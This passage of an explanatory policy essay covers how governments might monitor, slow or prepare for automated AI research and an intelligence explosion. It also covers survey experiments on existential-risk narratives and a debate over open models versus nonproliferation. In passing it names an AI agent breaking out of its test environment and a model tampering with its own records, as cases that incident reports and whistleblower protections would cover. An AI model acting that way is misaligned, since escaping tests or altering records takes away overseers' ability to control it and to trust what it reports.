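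Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities. The most immediate is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They suggest requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and what goes wrong with internal systems. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power stations.

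Chan and colleagues' second priority is the ability to steer or slow automated research. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could prepare procedures for pausing particular work in data centres and develop ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement. They could also run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, to reduce the risk of conflict between countries. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except a favourite.

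The third is to prepare society for the effects. Governments could write emergency plans, fund better medical defences against biological attacks and learn to make decisions faster. Faster decisions are especially valuable because they shorten the lead time, which moves the act-by date later. In the example with a five-year lead time and a 4% chance of arrival each year, cutting the lead time to three years lowers the chance of being unprepared from 20% to 12%.

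These are all proposals to consider, and Chan and colleagues do not estimate their costs. The reporting requirements are easiest to defend, because they would be useful even if the reports showed that no intelligence explosion was coming. A cap on capabilities would need much stronger evidence.

### Do distant fears crowd out present harms?

Many critics think that talk of superintelligence does harm by drawing attention away from biased software, faked images and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

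Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their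 impact would be.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, or that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
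| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the standard and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

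This is good evidence against the idea that one frightening story makes people worry less about other risks, but it is much weaker evidence about politics. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, while legislators have limited time to divide among risks. If a committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year, a hearing on superintelligence takes the place of one on another AI issue.

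To measure whether attention to existential risk has drawn resources away from current harms, researchers would have to count hearings, bills, staff and grants before and after that attention increased. Even then, the total might have grown because fear of superintelligence brought new money and politicians to the whole subject. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts, as its title suggests, that work on current harms has lost resources. Many of the forum's readers care about existential risk, so they would welcome this conclusion.

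People who want laws against superintelligence may win more support by starting with AI's present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the threat involves them. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. However, voters who support rules on chatbots and jobs have not necessarily agreed to limits on AI research.

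### Measures that serve both concerns

Several researchers have tried to reconcile the two camps. Baum (2016) argued that better links between governments and AI experts would help with both short-term and long-term threats. Computer scientists have less of a tradition of advising on policy than nuclear engineers or biotechnologists, and AI companies pay far more than governments do. Officials who do not understand the technology may miss a real danger or impose unnecessary rules on the industry.

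Seth Baum later named the camps "presentists" and "futurists". Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also called for bridges between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone question the division itself. They find that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they might be.

Separating how new a technology is from how long its effects last reveals neglected problems. A simple program that decides who gets a loan is existing technology, but if it keeps families poor for generations, its effects are long-term. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and the gradual loss of human influence belong in the same category. A committee that divided its time between "present harms" and "superintelligence" could easily miss them both.

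Some measures address both present harms and the risk from superintelligence, so governments can adopt them without deciding which camp is right. A requirement to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as an agent that breaks out of its test environment. Whistleblower protections help an employee who has found discrimination and one who has found a model tampering with its own records. Better security at waterworks and hospitals protects them from criminals now and from more capable AI later.

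Elsewhere the two concerns conflict, and Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise will not remove the conflict. Spreading power widely helps if the main danger is that people and companies will misuse AI. That means encouraging competition, allowing open models and giving defenders access to the best tools. But if the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, each additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong, so it helps to have only a few and watch them closely.

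Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the second approach, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that enforcement would become more intrusive as training became cheaper. They also argue that if thousands of applications relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all. They recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, while staying ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, because even a government that stopped new releases could not take back models already released.

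A government could reduce the conflict by allowing open release of models well behind the leading ones, whose dangers people have had time to study, and applying stricter rules only to the few companies with the most advanced systems. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating the strongest reporting and auditing duties on such companies. Some conflict would remain, because the most advanced systems of one year become widely available soon afterwards.

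### Laws and promises by the end of 2026

The binding laws so far are mostly about openness and preparation. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and assess catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties.

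None of these laws bans superintelligence or limits how much AI research machines may do. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed a ban and say they will introduce a bill, but it would have no legal force unless enacted.

The companies' own safety policies deal with automated research more directly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have listed AI that improves AI among the capabilities they track. But a company can rewrite its policy, and it usually decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold.

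OpenAI stopped part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, and the heads of several companies said in September that the industry should slow down. A pause after an incident gives engineers time to repair a particular fault, but it does not commit the company to stopping next time, and a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that continues. This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of verifying an agreement before one exists.

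The largest gap is in information about how companies use AI in their own research. Chan and colleagues concluded that Californian, New York and European reporting rules either cover this use inadequately or do not specify which figures to report. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures voluntarily, but they choose what to measure and what to leave out. California took a year to turn SB 53 from a bill into a law in force, while the share of research at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months.
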